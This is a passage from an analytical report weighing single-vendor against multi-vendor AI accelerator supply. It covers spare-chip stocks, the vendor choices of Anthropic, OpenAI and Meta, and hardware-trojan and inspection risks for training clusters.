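Spares add little to the cost because the number of broken chips is more predictable in a large pool. With an average of 400 under repair, the usual variation is about √400 = 20, so a stock of 460 covers the average plus three times the variation. Two pools would average 200 each, with a variation of about 14, so each needs roughly 242 spares. These stocks cover only ordinary failures, and no reasonable stock would replace a whole pool that stopped at once.

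In this example, idle accelerators cost far more than the engineers. This would probably hold under other reasonable assumptions, because chips account for most of the cost of a data centre. Maginative's *Anthropic Secures 1M Google TPUs While Keeping Amazon as Primary Training Partner* gives industry estimates of about $50 billion for a one-gigawatt site, including about $35 billion for chips. An operator can reduce idle time by keeping a queue of smaller jobs that can run on either pool.

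Smaller orders might not raise the price, because a buyer that can move its work elsewhere has more bargaining power, which could save it more than a volume discount would. Meta also buys the MI350X because its total cost is lower than the B200's, according to Zhang and colleagues, even though the B200 does more work per watt.

The other two layouts avoid some of these drawbacks. Using a different vendor for each layer requires only one set of accelerator code and leaves no pool idle, but the operator has to vet three suppliers and may lose features that work only between one company's NICs and switches. A checking pool takes 1,000 accelerators ($35 million) away from training and needs a second version of the code, which has to be correct but not especially fast. Without the kind of tuning that made one of Meta's models 1.5 times as fast on AMD's chips, the pool could repeat about 0.67%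 of the training steps instead of 1%.

### What operators do, and their reasons

Anthropic has discussed its use of several vendors more openly than most. *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* (October 2025) named three platforms, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and called Amazon the company's primary training partner. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in April that it trains and runs Claude on all three. Its stated reasons were matching each workload to the best chip and giving customers better performance and greater resilience.

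AMD's GPUs had become a fourth platform by the October filing. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* quotes Anthropic as managing its capacity "as a single, fungible pool", which took years to build. The software directs each workload to the chips where it is most productive. Maginative similarly describes TPUs for certain training runs and Trainium for Project Rainier, a very large cluster that Amazon built. Both descriptions are consistent with running each job entirely on one vendor's chips, although neither rules out splitting a job across vendors.

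Analysts who spoke to the press about the filing emphasised money and supply. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy said that a customer able to shift work across four platforms "negotiates very differently", and Ashish Nadkarni of IDC said the approach makes Anthropic less vulnerable to changes in Nvidia's supply. Moorhead also warned that switching is hardest for training and that only the biggest AI companies can afford it.

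OpenAI is adding vendors as well. Mint repeats a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI intends to buy Google's chips to add computing power quickly. OpenAI has also announced plans to use its own chips, and Downing links the company to AMD's rack systems. None of these reports describes a single training run that uses chips from more than one vendor.

Meta uses several vendors for cost, supply and a better match between models and chips. It has run inference on AMD GPUs since 2024. Zhang and colleagues report that model types able to run on AMD now account for over 60% of Meta's production models, weighted by resource use. All the training jobs they compare ran on one vendor's chips. Downing says Meta also uses TPUs in production.

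The sources cited here describe Google and Microsoft mainly as suppliers of chips and cloud computing to others, although both also design accelerators. None of them gives either company's own reasons for using several vendors or describes how it divides its training jobs, so it is unclear whether they run mixed jobs.

The strongest reasons for a mixed job come from operators that cannot get enough of one chip. Wang and colleagues mention data centres that grow over several hardware generations, and cloud customers who have to rent whatever servers are free. These reasons again concern cost and supply, and none of the companies' stated reasons above concerns altered chips.

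### The case for one well-inspected vendor

An operator with one vendor has fewer companies to trust and can examine each product more thoroughly, because it has only one set of firmware to audit and one supply chain to trace. A single order for 100,000 accelerators may also give it enough influence to demand the chip's layout files, which its inspectors need to compare with images of the finished chip. A buyer of 1,000 accelerators for a checking pool is unlikely to get them.

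Suppose thorough inspection cuts the chance of an undetected compromise at one foundry from 5% to 2%, while splitting the same budget between two foundries cuts the chance to 3% at each. With two pools that both hold the model, the chance of a leak is 5.9%, almost three times the single vendor's 2%. The chance that both pools stop is 0.09%, compared with a 2% chance that the single vendor's cluster stops. An operator should therefore choose the single vendor if it mainly fears theft and the two pools if it mainly fears a stoppage.

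Using more suppliers can also create more conflicts of interest. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and that Anthropic warns in its filing that cloud providers could favour their own competing AI models. A company that rents accelerators from several clouds may find them harder to inspect than a company that owns its machines.

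Meta's experience supports running tests beyond the vendor's own. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta's screening of new servers caught more than twice as much silent data corruption as the vendor's health tool. But the screening looks for chips that make errors during the test, so it would miss a trojan that stays dormant and causes no errors.

Inspecting the circuit itself could find a dormant trojan, but Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor that their own inspection method failed to detect. If inspectors missed a trojan like that, an operator with only one accelerator vendor would have no unaffected accelerators to restart on.
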